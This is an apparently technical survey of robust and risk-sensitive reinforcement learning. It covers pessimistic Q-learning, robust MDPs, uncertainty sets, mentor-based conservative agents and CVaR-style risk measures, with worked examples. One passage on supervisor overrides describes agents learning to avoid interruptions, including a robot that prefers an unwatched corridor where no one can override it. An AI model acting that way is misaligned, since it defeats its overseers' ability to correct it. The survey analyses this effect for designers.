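V(s) = (1 − ρ) max Q(s, a) + ρ min Q(s, a)

where ρ is the takeover probability. This is Gaskett's mix, derived as the solution to a problem with a real adversary. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every value. The optimistic estimate guides the agent and the pessimistic one guides the adversary. With high probability, the policy's true return under attack lies between the two, so the designer gets a guaranteed range as well as a policy.

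When d is small, the number of attempts required grows in proportion to SAH³/d², apart from logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in the task and d the acceptable shortfall from the best return. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. A version that does not learn a model has a bound that grows with H⁵ instead of H³, which makes it 10,000 times as large for a task of 100 steps.

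Liu and colleagues trained their agent on the cliff-walking task with ρ set to 0.2, then tested it with random actions and with an adversary that always moved it one square down. Overall, the agent earned much more reward than a comparable algorithm without protection, and it learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. Like the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, it carries out the adversary's actions during training, which Liu and colleagues intend to take place in simulation.

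### Overrides by a supervisor

An agent can also lose control because a human supervisor intervenes to prevent an accident. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) developed the modified-action Markov decision process, which describes any situation where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. They found that, in the long run, some common learning algorithms completely ignore such changes, while others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce reward. Developers can therefore choose an algorithm that will not learn to get around interruptions.

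The beta rule fits this kind of override badly because it assumes that whoever takes over will choose the most harmful action. If β is the same everywhere, the agent at least has no reason to avoid the supervisor, since its route doesn't change the assumed chance of a takeover. However, Klima and colleagues allow this chance to depend on the state, and Tessler and colleagues mention the same possibility.

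Suppose a robot can use two corridors. In each, the best next action is worth 10 and the worst is worth 4. A supervisor watches one corridor and takes over on 20 per cent of steps, and the other is unwatched. The rule gives the watched corridor a value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 and the other a value of 10, so the robot learns to take the unwatched one, where nobody can override it. A more accurate estimate of the override rate would therefore make the robot harder to supervise.

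### Choosing the pessimism weight

Mahajan and Seymour say the method's main practical limitation is having to specify the degree of pessimism. They interpret β as a subjective weight, which also lets psychologists use it to model anxiety. An engineer with records of faults or attacks can instead treat β as a probability and estimate it.

β is the probability for each decision, so its value depends on how often the agent decides. A robot that loses control in one second out of ten has a β of 0.1 if it makes one decision per second. If it makes ten decisions per second, a β of about 0.0105 gives the same chance of a takeover in each second. Keeping β at 0.1 would imply at least one takeover in about 65 per cent of seconds.

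The designer also has to decide how to model a loss of control. Suppose a state has four actions worth 10, 9, 9 and −100. An adversary with a 10 per cent chance of taking over lowers the state's value from 10 to −1. A fault that picks an action at random 10 per cent of the time lowers it only to 7.2, which is equivalent to a β of about 0.025. Using the fault rate as β would therefore overstate the loss about fourfold. Klima and colleagues' general method avoids this problem by letting the designer specify any alternative controller, including a random one.

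If β only expresses caution, its effect depends on the size of the penalties. In the edge-and-detour example, changing the worst value from −100 to −1,000 lowers the β at which the robot changes route from 0.046 to about 0.005. The effect also depends on which actions are available. If every state includes a disastrous action that the agent would never choose, such as switching off its own brakes, the rule still counts that action at every step. Each extra step then adds risk, which favours short routes even where a longer one is otherwise safer.

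Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021) object in *Balanced Q-learning* that a fixed weight requires the designer to know in advance which weight suits the environment. Their algorithm adjusts the weight during learning. It starts fully optimistic, then becomes more pessimistic when results fall short of the old estimate and more optimistic when they exceed it. On the cliff-walking task, its agent stayed further from the edge than an agent using ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm also had the highest average score in all five simplified Atari games tested, including about 85 in Space Invaders against 44 for the next best method.

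These gains come partly from correcting a bias in Q-learning. When estimates are noisy, the highest of several tends to be too high and the lowest too low, so mixing them cancels some of the error. If four actions are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum is about 1.03 too high on average. A β of 0.1 reduces this bias to about 0.82, and a β of 0.5 removes it.

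The adaptive weight is less suitable as a safety margin. Unless the weight reaches 0 or 1, each adjustment is equivalent to adding a fixed fraction of the last temporal-difference error to the new estimate. This speeds up learning from surprises, but it does not measure how likely the agent is to lose control. It also does little to make an agent cautious before its first accident.

A designer without reliable fault data can instead train the agent in simulation with several values of β and see where its behaviour changes. In the edge-and-detour example, the agent makes the same choice for any β above 0.046, so the designer doesn't need a precise estimate if the true risk is clearly higher. If the plausible values fall on both sides of the threshold, the designer has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the longer route.

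## Planning for the worst plausible model of the world

An agent can also cause harm because its transition probabilities are wrong. Designers usually estimate these from limited data or take them from a simulator, and a policy that is optimal under the estimates can do badly under the true probabilities. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set of plausible models, called the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average return under the worst model in the set.

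Researchers had studied such problems since the 1970s. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002; journal version 2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) set out the modern theory.

### The objective and the robust Bellman equation

The agent looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over P of the average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

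where P ranges over the uncertainty set. The literature often describes this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, nature, picks the model.

Suppose the delivery robot does not know how often its risky route ends in a collision. The route returns 12 without a collision and −100 with one, so if the collision rate is p, its average return is 12 − 112p. The safe route always returns 10, which is better once p exceeds about 1.8 per cent. If the set contains every rate from 0 to 3 per cent, a robust agent plans for 3 per cent, values the risky route at 8.64, and takes the safe one. The worst-case criterion would value the risky route at −100 for any collision rate above zero, whereas the robust agent still averages over chance and is pessimistic only about the probabilities.

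For Q-values, the objective becomes the robust Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = min over p of Σ p(s′)[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here p ranges over the next-state distributions that the set allows for action a in state s. If the set holds one distribution, this is the equation that ordinary Q-learning solves. If it holds every distribution over the states that a could lead to, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst state, which gives the values of Q-hat-learning. Enlarging the set therefore moves the agent from the average case towards the worst case.

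Iyengar proved that repeated updates converge to a single solution because each round shrinks the differences between tables, as in beta-pessimistic Q-learning. Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests, robust planning by repeated updates took about twice as long as ordinary planning with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

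Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent decides when to stop a changing process. The uncertainty set was a 95 per cent confidence region around estimated probabilities. The robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimates were exactly right, and more than 2.5 times as much under the worst model in the set. Because the robust policy was optimal for that set, it could not have done worse in the second comparison, so only the size of the gain is informative. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

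### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only if the choice of model for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other, a property called rectangularity.

Without rectangularity, the problem can become intractable. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that computing the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. In the proof, the agent earns reward only in its starting state, and the worst-case model is the one that delays its return there the longest. Finding that delay amounts to deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which is a known NP-hard problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that non-rectangular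 sets also lack the updates that ordinary planning relies on to shrink the error at each step.

Rectangularity adds extra pessimism. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to a choice between two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1, the other leads to an empty room, and both rooms lead back to the start. The layout never changes, but the agent does not know it in advance. With γ at 0.9, an agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time, for a guaranteed average return of about 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see where the chosen door leads, and then always use the door to the reward, for a return of about 4.29.

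If the worst case is taken separately for each door, both doors lead to an empty room. The guaranteed return then falls to 0, although no layout in the original set has two empty rooms.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but not for each action. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains that nature must then commit to its choice before it observes the agent's action. Under this condition, the coin-tossing agent in the example keeps its 2.37. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes another relaxation, r-rectangularity, in which transitions share a few underlying factors. Neither relaxation is a special case of the other.

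Links between different states can also matter. Iyengar describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is exactly one in three. Under rectangularity, the worst case can use a different mix at each stage. The first stage can have no blue balls, so the ball is probably green, and the second can have no green balls, so a ball known not to be green is probably blue. If the uncertainty set allows any mix of blue and green, the worst-case chance of red falls to one in nine.

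Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that, with a separate set of possible models for each state and action, the guaranteed return in discounted tasks without a fixed end is the same whether the model stays fixed or changes at every step. The pessimism comes instead from ignoring how errors in different states and actions are linked. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that these "rectangular" models tend to produce overly conservative policies that earn poor returns when the model's errors are small.

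### Intervals and balls

The simplest uncertainty set gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue against these intervals because they can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly. If an action has many possible next states, the errors in their estimated probabilities are unlikely to all point in the harmful direction, but the intervals allow a worst case in which they all do, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1.

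A divergence ball limits the combined error instead. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′))

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is zero when a distribution p equals the estimate q, and it grows as p moves away from q. Iyengar's set contains every p with D(p‖q) ≤ t. Statistical theory gives a suitable t for a chosen confidence level. For two possible outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, t is about 3.84/(2n), where n is the number of observations.

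Suppose the delivery robot has had one collision in 100 trips on the risky route. Then t is about 0.019, and the set includes collision rates of up to about 3.5 per cent. The risky route's robust value is about 8.1, so the robot takes the safe route. After 10 collisions in 1,000 trips, the estimated collision rate is the same, but the upper limit falls to about 1.7 per cent. The robust value rises to about 10.1, and the robot takes the risky route. The robot can still collide by chance, and a robust agent accepts that risk if the average outcome is good enough.

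The order of p and q matters most for disasters that have not happened yet. If the robot has made 50 trips without a collision, its estimate q for a collision is zero. Any p above zero then makes the divergence infinite, so Iyengar's set rules out collisions. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a likelihood set, which reverses the order and limits D(q‖p). With the same formula for t, this set allows collision rates up to about 3.8 per cent after those 50 trips, and the robot stays on the safe route. Even the likelihood set works only if the designer has listed a collision as a possible outcome.

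A Wasserstein ball limits the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves, so it needs a measure of distance between states. A radius of 0.1 allows 10 per cent of the probability to move by one square, or 1 per cent by ten squares. On the cliff-walking grid, this makes the squares beside the edge much more dangerous than those in the top row. The ball can include transitions to states that the agent has never reached, provided they are close to states it has reached.

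### Contamination

The contamination set assumes that the estimated model is right most of the time and that anything at all can happen the rest of the time. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, define it as every distribution of the form (1 − R)p + Rq, where p is the nominal model, q is any distribution over states, and R is the contamination, between 0 and 1. Nature puts all of q on the worst state, so the robust value of the next state is

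(1 − R) × (nominal expected value) + R × (value of the worst state)

If the nominal expected value is 9, the worst state is worth −100 and R is 0.1, the robust value is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.9. The formula looks like the beta-pessimistic rule, but here the opponent picks the next state, whereas in that rule it picks the agent's next action.

A total-variation ball of the same size lets nature move up to 10 per cent of the probability from any states to any others. The ball contains the contamination set, so it is at least as pessimistic, although Wang and Zou state the opposite. Suppose the value of 9 is the average of two equally likely states worth 18 and 0. Under the total-variation ball, nature can take the whole 10 per cent from the better state, and the robust value falls to −2.8.

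*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends contamination because it suits systems that face random disturbances, attacks or outliers in the data, and because its simplicity makes the mathematics tractable. But it is so simple that the worst state is the same wherever the agent is. In a task that never ends, the pessimistic term therefore lowers every Q-value by the same amount and doesn't change which action looks best. The only other effect is the factor 1 − R on later values, so the agent behaves like an ordinary one with a discount factor of (1 − R)γ.

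With γ at 0.9 and R at 0.1, that factor is 0.81. A certain loss of 100 twenty steps ahead counts for about 12 to the ordinary agent, but only about 1.5 when the robust agent compares its actions. Adding contamination to make an agent cautious may therefore make it give less weight to distant dangers. In tasks that end, the agent incurs the penalty at every step until the end, which can make it favour shorter routes instead. Restricting q to states that can follow from the current one avoids both effects, because the worst state then depends on where the agent is.

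### Robust Q-learning

Wang and Zou turned the contamination set into a learning rule that needs no model of the environment. They state it in costs. In terms of rewards, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ((1 − R) max Q(s′, a′) + R min V(u)) − Q(s, a)]

where V(u) is the highest Q-value in state u and the minimum covers all states. The agent stores the same table as in ordinary Q-learning. It can learn from a simulator and still prepare for a real environment that differs from it. As with beta-pessimistic Q-learning, though, a disaster has no effect until its value is in the table.

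The table converges to the correct robust values under the usual conditions on learning rates. The main term in Wang and Zou's bound on the number of steps required is proportional to

1/(μ(1 − γ)⁵d²)

where d is the acceptable error and μ is the share of time that the agent spends on its least-visited state and action. The bound for ordinary Q-learning has the same form, so robustness adds at most a constant factor. Both are expensive. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this term by 100,000, and a dangerous action that the agent tries once in a million steps makes μ no more than one in a million.

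Wang and Zou compared robust Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning on two standard tasks, crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole. They disturbed the training environment with random jumps to other states, but left the test environment undisturbed. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward overall, and its lead grew with the disturbance. However, these results do not test the guarantee, because the test environment lay outside the uncertainty set. Contamination can add transitions to the training model but cannot remove the random jumps already in it.

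*Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this method. It uses the same set and update for the same reason, because a policy from ordinary Q-learning can perform significantly worse when the true transitions differ from those in training.

### Training against an adversary

In large problems, a designer can train a second network as an adversary to the agent. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the adversary controls parameters of the environment and learns to reduce the agent's reward. Each network is held fixed while the other learns. The designer does not have to calculate the worst model, but does need a simulator whose behaviour the adversary can change.

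Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say the main difficulty is balancing the two learners. Alternating between them can also produce a cycle. In the two-door example, if each learner trained fully before the other's turn, an agent without memory would learn to use the left door, the adversary would move the reward to the right, and the agent would follow. They would never settle on the robust policy, which is to choose a door by coin toss.

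Wang and Zou compared their method with this kind of training on a simulated taxi. The environment sent the taxi to the worst state with a set probability, which is the danger the contamination set describes. Robust Q-learning earned more reward and varied less during training. The task was small enough to store the values in a table, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method would perform with neural networks.

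### Pessimism about whole world-models

Robust Markov decision processes assume that the agent has a roughly accurate model of every state. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that the agent could learn such a model only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid. Their agent instead considers a countable collection of complete world-models, in which the next observation may depend on the entire past.

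The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. At each step, it collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy whose average return is highest under the worst of these models for that policy. With β at 0.95, the models it ignores have a combined probability below 5 per cent.

Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. If that value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, it defers to the mentor. For example, if the pessimistic value is 0.4 and the mentor's is 0.7, the agent defers when the margin is 0.2 but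 not when it is 0.5. It also defers if every action has a pessimistic value of zero, the lowest possible.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first.

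The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor, is at most

(1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c comes from an ingenious step in the proof. For every event, the collection contains a "doom" model that matches the truth until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can tell the two models apart before the event, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed at c. If β is high enough, the doom model remains among those the agent considers, and any plan that would cause the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The designers never have to describe the event or even think of it.

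The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor acts, since this can raise w, the probability of the true model. If w rose to 0.5, β could fall to 0.999995. But c would not increase, because the same observations support the doom model as well as the true one.

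The guarantee also depends on idealised assumptions. The agent's collections of models must include the true environment and the true mentor, and the rewards it actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. The mentor must not cause the catastrophe, because the agent may repeat anything that has a precedent. The performance results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for rich collections of models. They hope that workable approximations will keep some of these properties.

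### Learning which set is true

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) criticise most robust reinforcement learning for training in a simulator and assuming an uncertainty ball around it, which requires a good simulator. Their agent learns directly in the real environment, starting from a class of possible models. Each model assigns every decision a set of probability distributions, and nature may pick a different one from that set each time, depending on what has happened so far. For a household robot, a model could give precise probabilities for how objects move but only a broad set of distributions for what people do.

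Regret here is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best return that the true model guarantees. The comparison is not with the best policy in hindsight because earlier work found problems where that regret grows exponentially with the length of the task. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, the agent's regret over T attempts provably grows no faster than H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3).

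Halving the average loss per attempt takes four times as many attempts under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. With 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes the better bound after about 40 attempts for 10 states, but only after about 400 million for 100 states. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T.

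Low regret does not make learning safe, because the agent may cause serious harm in early attempts as long as its average improves. The setting also gives it a fresh start each time. Cohen and Hutter study environments where some mistakes are permanent, and note that regret bounds of this kind are impossible there.

### Choosing the set

An obvious objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the set of models. A set that is too small leaves out the true model and gives no protection, but if the set is too large, every action looks disastrous and the agent does nothing useful.

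Statistics can determine how large the set of plausible models should be when the only problem is a shortage of data. Even then, if 20 state-action pairs each have a 95 per cent confidence set and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 sets contain the true values is only about 36 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent requires about 99.7 per cent confidence in each, which makes every set larger and the agent more pessimistic. Confidence sets also can't account for a change in the environment or an outcome that the designer left out.

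The size may not need to be exact. In a route-planning example, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time even with a crude guess at the uncertainty. The delivery robot makes the same choice for any upper limit on the collision rate above 1.8 per cent.

The shape of the set can matter more than its size. Suppose the delivery robot can also stay in its depot, for a guaranteed return of 0, and the designer applies contamination equally to both routes, with −100 as the worst outcome. The risky route has the higher nominal average, 10.88 against 10, so it also has the higher robust value at every contamination level below 1. The robot takes the risky route until the contamination R reaches about 0.098, then stays in the depot, and never takes the safe route. A set that covers only the uncertain collision rate on the risky route would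 easily make it choose the safe one.

Appel and Kosoy's approach requires less of the designer, who supplies a class of candidate sets instead of a single set, though the class must still contain a true model. In Cohen and Hutter's approach, the models' predictions about the agent's own behaviour become accurate as data accumulate, and the agent asks its mentor if it expects every action to lead to disaster. A robot without a mentor needs a default action that is safe under every model in the set, such as stopping, which is usually possible for a delivery robot but not for a helicopter in flight.

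## Risk measures between the average and the worst case

Risk measures offer a compromise between maximising the average return and planning for the worst case. Each measure turns the whole range of possible returns into one score.

A gamble pays 10 with probability 0.90, 0 with probability 0.09 and −100 with probability 0.01. Its average is 9 − 1 = 8, so an agent that maximises the average prefers it to a certain 5. A worst-case agent values the gamble at −100 and takes the 5.

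### Exponential utility

The entropic risk measure (ERM) takes the exponential average used in risk-sensitive control and converts it back into units of reward:

ERM(X) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)]

Here X is the return, E is the average, and θ is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. The measure approaches the average as θ approaches zero, and the worst case as θ grows. For small θ, a Taylor expansion gives

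ERM(X) ≈ average − (θ/2) × variance

The gamble has a variance of 126. The approximation works well at first and then fails badly:

| θ | Exact value | Mean-variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | −15.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | −54.0 | 1.7 |

The exponential magnifies a loss of 100 far more than squaring does. An agent using the exact formula switches to the guaranteed 5 when θ reaches about 0.021.

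The right θ depends on the units of reward. If a designer switches from dollars to cents, the agent's choices may change unless the designer also divides θ by 100. Discounting makes the agent less risk-averse about later events, because scaling down a reward has the same effect as scaling down θ. With γ at 0.9, the effective θ for events twenty steps away is 12 per cent of the original.

### Variance penalties

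A designer can also penalise variance directly by having the agent maximise average − λ × variance. The gamble then scores 8 − 126λ, so the agent prefers the certain 5 once λ exceeds about 0.024.

Mahajan and Seymour object that penalizing variance treats good and bad surprises as equally undesirable. Reflecting the gamble about its average gives one that pays 6 with probability 0.90, 16 with probability 0.09 and 116 with probability 0.01. The reflected gamble has the same average and variance as the original, so with λ at 0.05 both score 1.7. The agent would therefore choose a certain 5 over a gamble that never pays less than 6. The exact exponential measure avoids this mistake because it values the reflected gamble above 6 for every θ.

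### Unequal weights for good and bad surprises

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a criterion less restrictive than the worst case that an agent could learn without a model. They saw no obvious way to build such an algorithm from exponential utility. Their method transforms the temporal-difference error δ instead of the return:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(1 − k)δ if δ is positive or zero

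Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η(1 + k)δ if δ is negative

The parameter k lies between −1 and 1, and positive values make the agent cautious. Suppose the gamble's entry is 8, k is 0.5 and η is 0.1. A payment of 10 raises the entry by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, while a loss of 100 lowers it by 0.1 × 1.5 × 108 = 16.2.

The entry settles where the weighted rises and falls balance. For the gamble, it settles at 8 when k is 0, 5 when k is 0.5, and 0 when k is 0.8. When k is 1, the entry can only fall, as in Q-hat-learning. Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that their algorithms converge with probability 1 under the usual conditions.

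A later paper with the same title, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, shows that applying a utility function to temporal-difference errors in effect changes the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. With k at 0.5, the agent values the gamble as if the disaster had a probability of 2.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the payment of 10 had a probability of 75 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

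### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At 10 per cent, the gamble's worst outcomes are the 1 per cent that lose 100 and the 9 per cent that pay nothing:

(0.01 × (−100) + 0.09 × 0)/0.10 = −10

At the 1 per cent level, CVaR includes only the disaster, so it is −100. At 100 per cent, it is the ordinary average, 8. The certain 5 has a higher CVaR than the gamble at every level below 40 per cent.

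Unlike value at risk, CVaR reflects the size of rare losses. It ignores returns above its cut-off, so it neither penalises nor rewards unusually good outcomes. If the gamble's usual payment rose from 10 to 1,000, its CVaR at 10 per cent would still be −10, and the agent would still take the certain 5.

### One level for the whole task, or the same level at every step

In a task with several steps, fixed CVaR applies CVaR once to the total return, while nested CVaR reapplies it at every step, at the same level, to the value of what comes next.

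Suppose a robot's trip goes smoothly with probability 0.9 and returns 10. Otherwise, the robot meets an obstruction and can either push on, which returns 0 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, or turn back, which always returns −20. If it always pushes on, the trip has the same distribution of returns as the gamble.

| Criterion | Push on | Turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 7 |
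| Fixed CVaR at 10 per cent | −10 | −20 |
| Nested CVaR at 10 per cent | −100 | −20 |

Under fixed CVaR the robot should push on, because the worst tenth of all trips are exactly those with an obstruction, and pushing on gives those trips a better average. Under nested CVaR it should turn back. The worst tenth of first steps is the obstruction, and the worst tenth of outcomes after an obstruction is the loss of 100, so pushing on scores −100.

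A robot that plans with CVaR at a fixed risk level may also depart from its plan, a problem called time inconsistency. If it meets the obstruction and recalculates the CVaR of the remaining trip at 10 per cent, it will turn back, contrary to its plan. To follow the original plan, the robot has to change its risk level as it goes. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) describe how to do this by multiplying the old level by the factor by which CVaR increases the probability of the state just reached. Here the factor is 10, so the level rises from 10 to 100 per cent and the robot maximises its average from then on.

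An agent can store this changing level as part of its state, and a 2015 algorithm used this to search for optimal policies. A counterexample published in 2023 showed that the algorithm could return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand trace the failure to its estimate of a policy's CVaR, which is an upper bound on the true value and can therefore make the policy look safer than it is. They also give a problem in which no single policy that uses the stored level is optimal for every starting level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. An agent can instead store the reward collected so far, but this total has no fixed limits and makes the set of states much larger.

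Nested measures avoid these changes of plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure must have a nested form. The risk level can change from step to step. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) reports an earlier result that an optimal plan for fixed CVaR is also consistent with a conditional CVaR whose level varies over time, though those levels are hard to find.

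Nested CVaR's score is hard to interpret because it depends on when the agent receives information as well as on the probabilities of the final returns. If the robot learned in a single step how pushing on turned out, the trip would score −10 instead of −100.

Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than fixed CVaR. Suppose a trip has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a certain loss of 10. Otherwise, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 500 and no loss the rest of the time. Nested CVaR at 10 per cent scores this second branch at −5, so the worst tenth of first steps is the certain loss. It therefore scores the trip at −10, and the rare loss has no effect. Fixed CVaR includes the rare loss and scores the trip at −14.4.

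Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only risk measures that are time-consistent and depend solely on the distribution of returns are the entropic risk measure and its two limits, the average and the worst case. If the measure must also double whenever all returns double, only the two limits remain. A designer who wants a measure between them therefore has to give up one of these three properties.

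### Learning with entropic risk

Exponential utility gives up the doubling property, and researchers have since found a way to learn it without a model. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of Q-learning for tasks without discounting:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[1 − exp(−θδ)]

When θ is 0.05, an error of +10 raises the entry by 0.39η, an error of −10 lowers it by 0.65η, and an error of −100 lowers it by 147η. The proof of convergence requires the errors to stay within set bounds. If an error falls outside them, the algorithm stops and returns minus infinity.

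A value of minus infinity can be correct. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the task has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step. The average return is −10, but the entropic value is minus infinity once θ reaches about 0.105, because the exponential weight on longer runs then grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks. Nested CVaR is also minus infinity in this task at any level up to 90 per cent, because the worst 90 per cent of outcomes at each step are those in which the task continues. Su warns that this can happen in undiscounted tasks generally.

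Entropic value at risk (EVaR) has the doubling property that ERM lacks. At level α, it is the highest value of ERM(X) + (log α)/θ over all positive θ. EVaR is never higher than CVaR, so it is at least as cautious. For the gamble at the 10 per cent level, EVaR is about −61 and CVaR is −10, although Su describes EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR.

In undiscounted tasks that always end, EVaR is finite and has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The algorithm in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* runs entropic Q-learning for several values of θ and keeps the best result. On a cliff-walking task with random slips, its estimates after about 20,000 samples matched those of a method given the transition probabilities.

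The comparison of risk levels in the same experiment is less convincing. Over 48,000 simulated attempts, the policy for α = 0.2 always had a positive return and averaged 1.92, while the policy for α = 0.6 averaged −0.074. EVaR cannot exceed the average, so the α = 0.2 policy should have the higher EVaR at both levels. Either the α = 0.6 policy was not optimal for its level or the reported figures contain an error.

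### When risk aversion amounts to robustness

The gamble's CVaR at 10 per cent equals its average payoff when an opponent who can make any outcome up to ten times as likely tries to lower that average. The opponent raises the probability of the disaster from 0.01 to 0.1 and the probability of receiving nothing from 0.09 to 0.9, which gives an average of −10. An agent that trusts its model but dislikes risk can therefore make the same choices as one that doubts its model and plans for the worst version of it.

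Grand-Clément sets out when this equivalence holds. With finitely many outcomes, it covers every coherent risk measure, which is one that meets four conditions:

- If one gamble never pays less than another, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- A weighted mix of two returns scores at least as high as the same mix of their scores.

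Any such score equals the lowest average over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as under the original distribution. For EVaR, the set is Iyengar's divergence ball with a radius of −log α. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with φ-Divergence-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2025) studies a wider family based on other divergences, with CVaR as a special case.

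The entropic measure fails the third condition. It corresponds to an opponent who may choose any distribution that gives zero probability to outcomes that are impossible under the original, but who incurs a penalty of 1/θ times the chosen distribution's divergence from the original. A variance penalty fails the first condition, as the reflected gamble shows, and corresponds to neither kind of opponent.

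Over many steps, nested coherent measures correspond to robust Markov decision processes with a separate uncertainty set for each state and action, provided the measure at each step depends only on the current state and action. Ordinary robust planning then works. Under fixed CVaR, the opponent has one budget for the whole trajectory, so raising a probability at one step leaves less for the others. This breaks rectangularity and makes planning hard. In the obstruction example, an opponent with a fixed budget can raise the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to at most 10 per cent, while a nested opponent can multiply the probability by ten twice, which makes disaster certain.

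Grand-Clément derives these results for evaluating a given deterministic policy. If the policy chooses actions at random, the set the opponent chooses from depends on the policy, and the problem is no longer a standard robust problem.

The equivalence leaves two practical differences. First, as with Iyengar's set, the opponent can only reweight outcomes with nonzero probability under the model, so no level of CVaR protects against a collision whose estimated probability is zero. Second, a statistical uncertainty set shrinks as data arrive, whereas a risk level stays where the designer set it. The divergence ball around the delivery robot's estimated collision rate corresponds to EVaR at about 98 per cent after 100 trips and about 99.8 per cent after 1,000, which is almost the plain average.

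Risk-averse training may help with changes that the equivalence does not cover. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent trained on average reward did significantly worse when the length changed. A pole of a different length can move in ways the original pole cannot, so reweighting the original outcomes would not guarantee protection.

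### Estimating the lower tail

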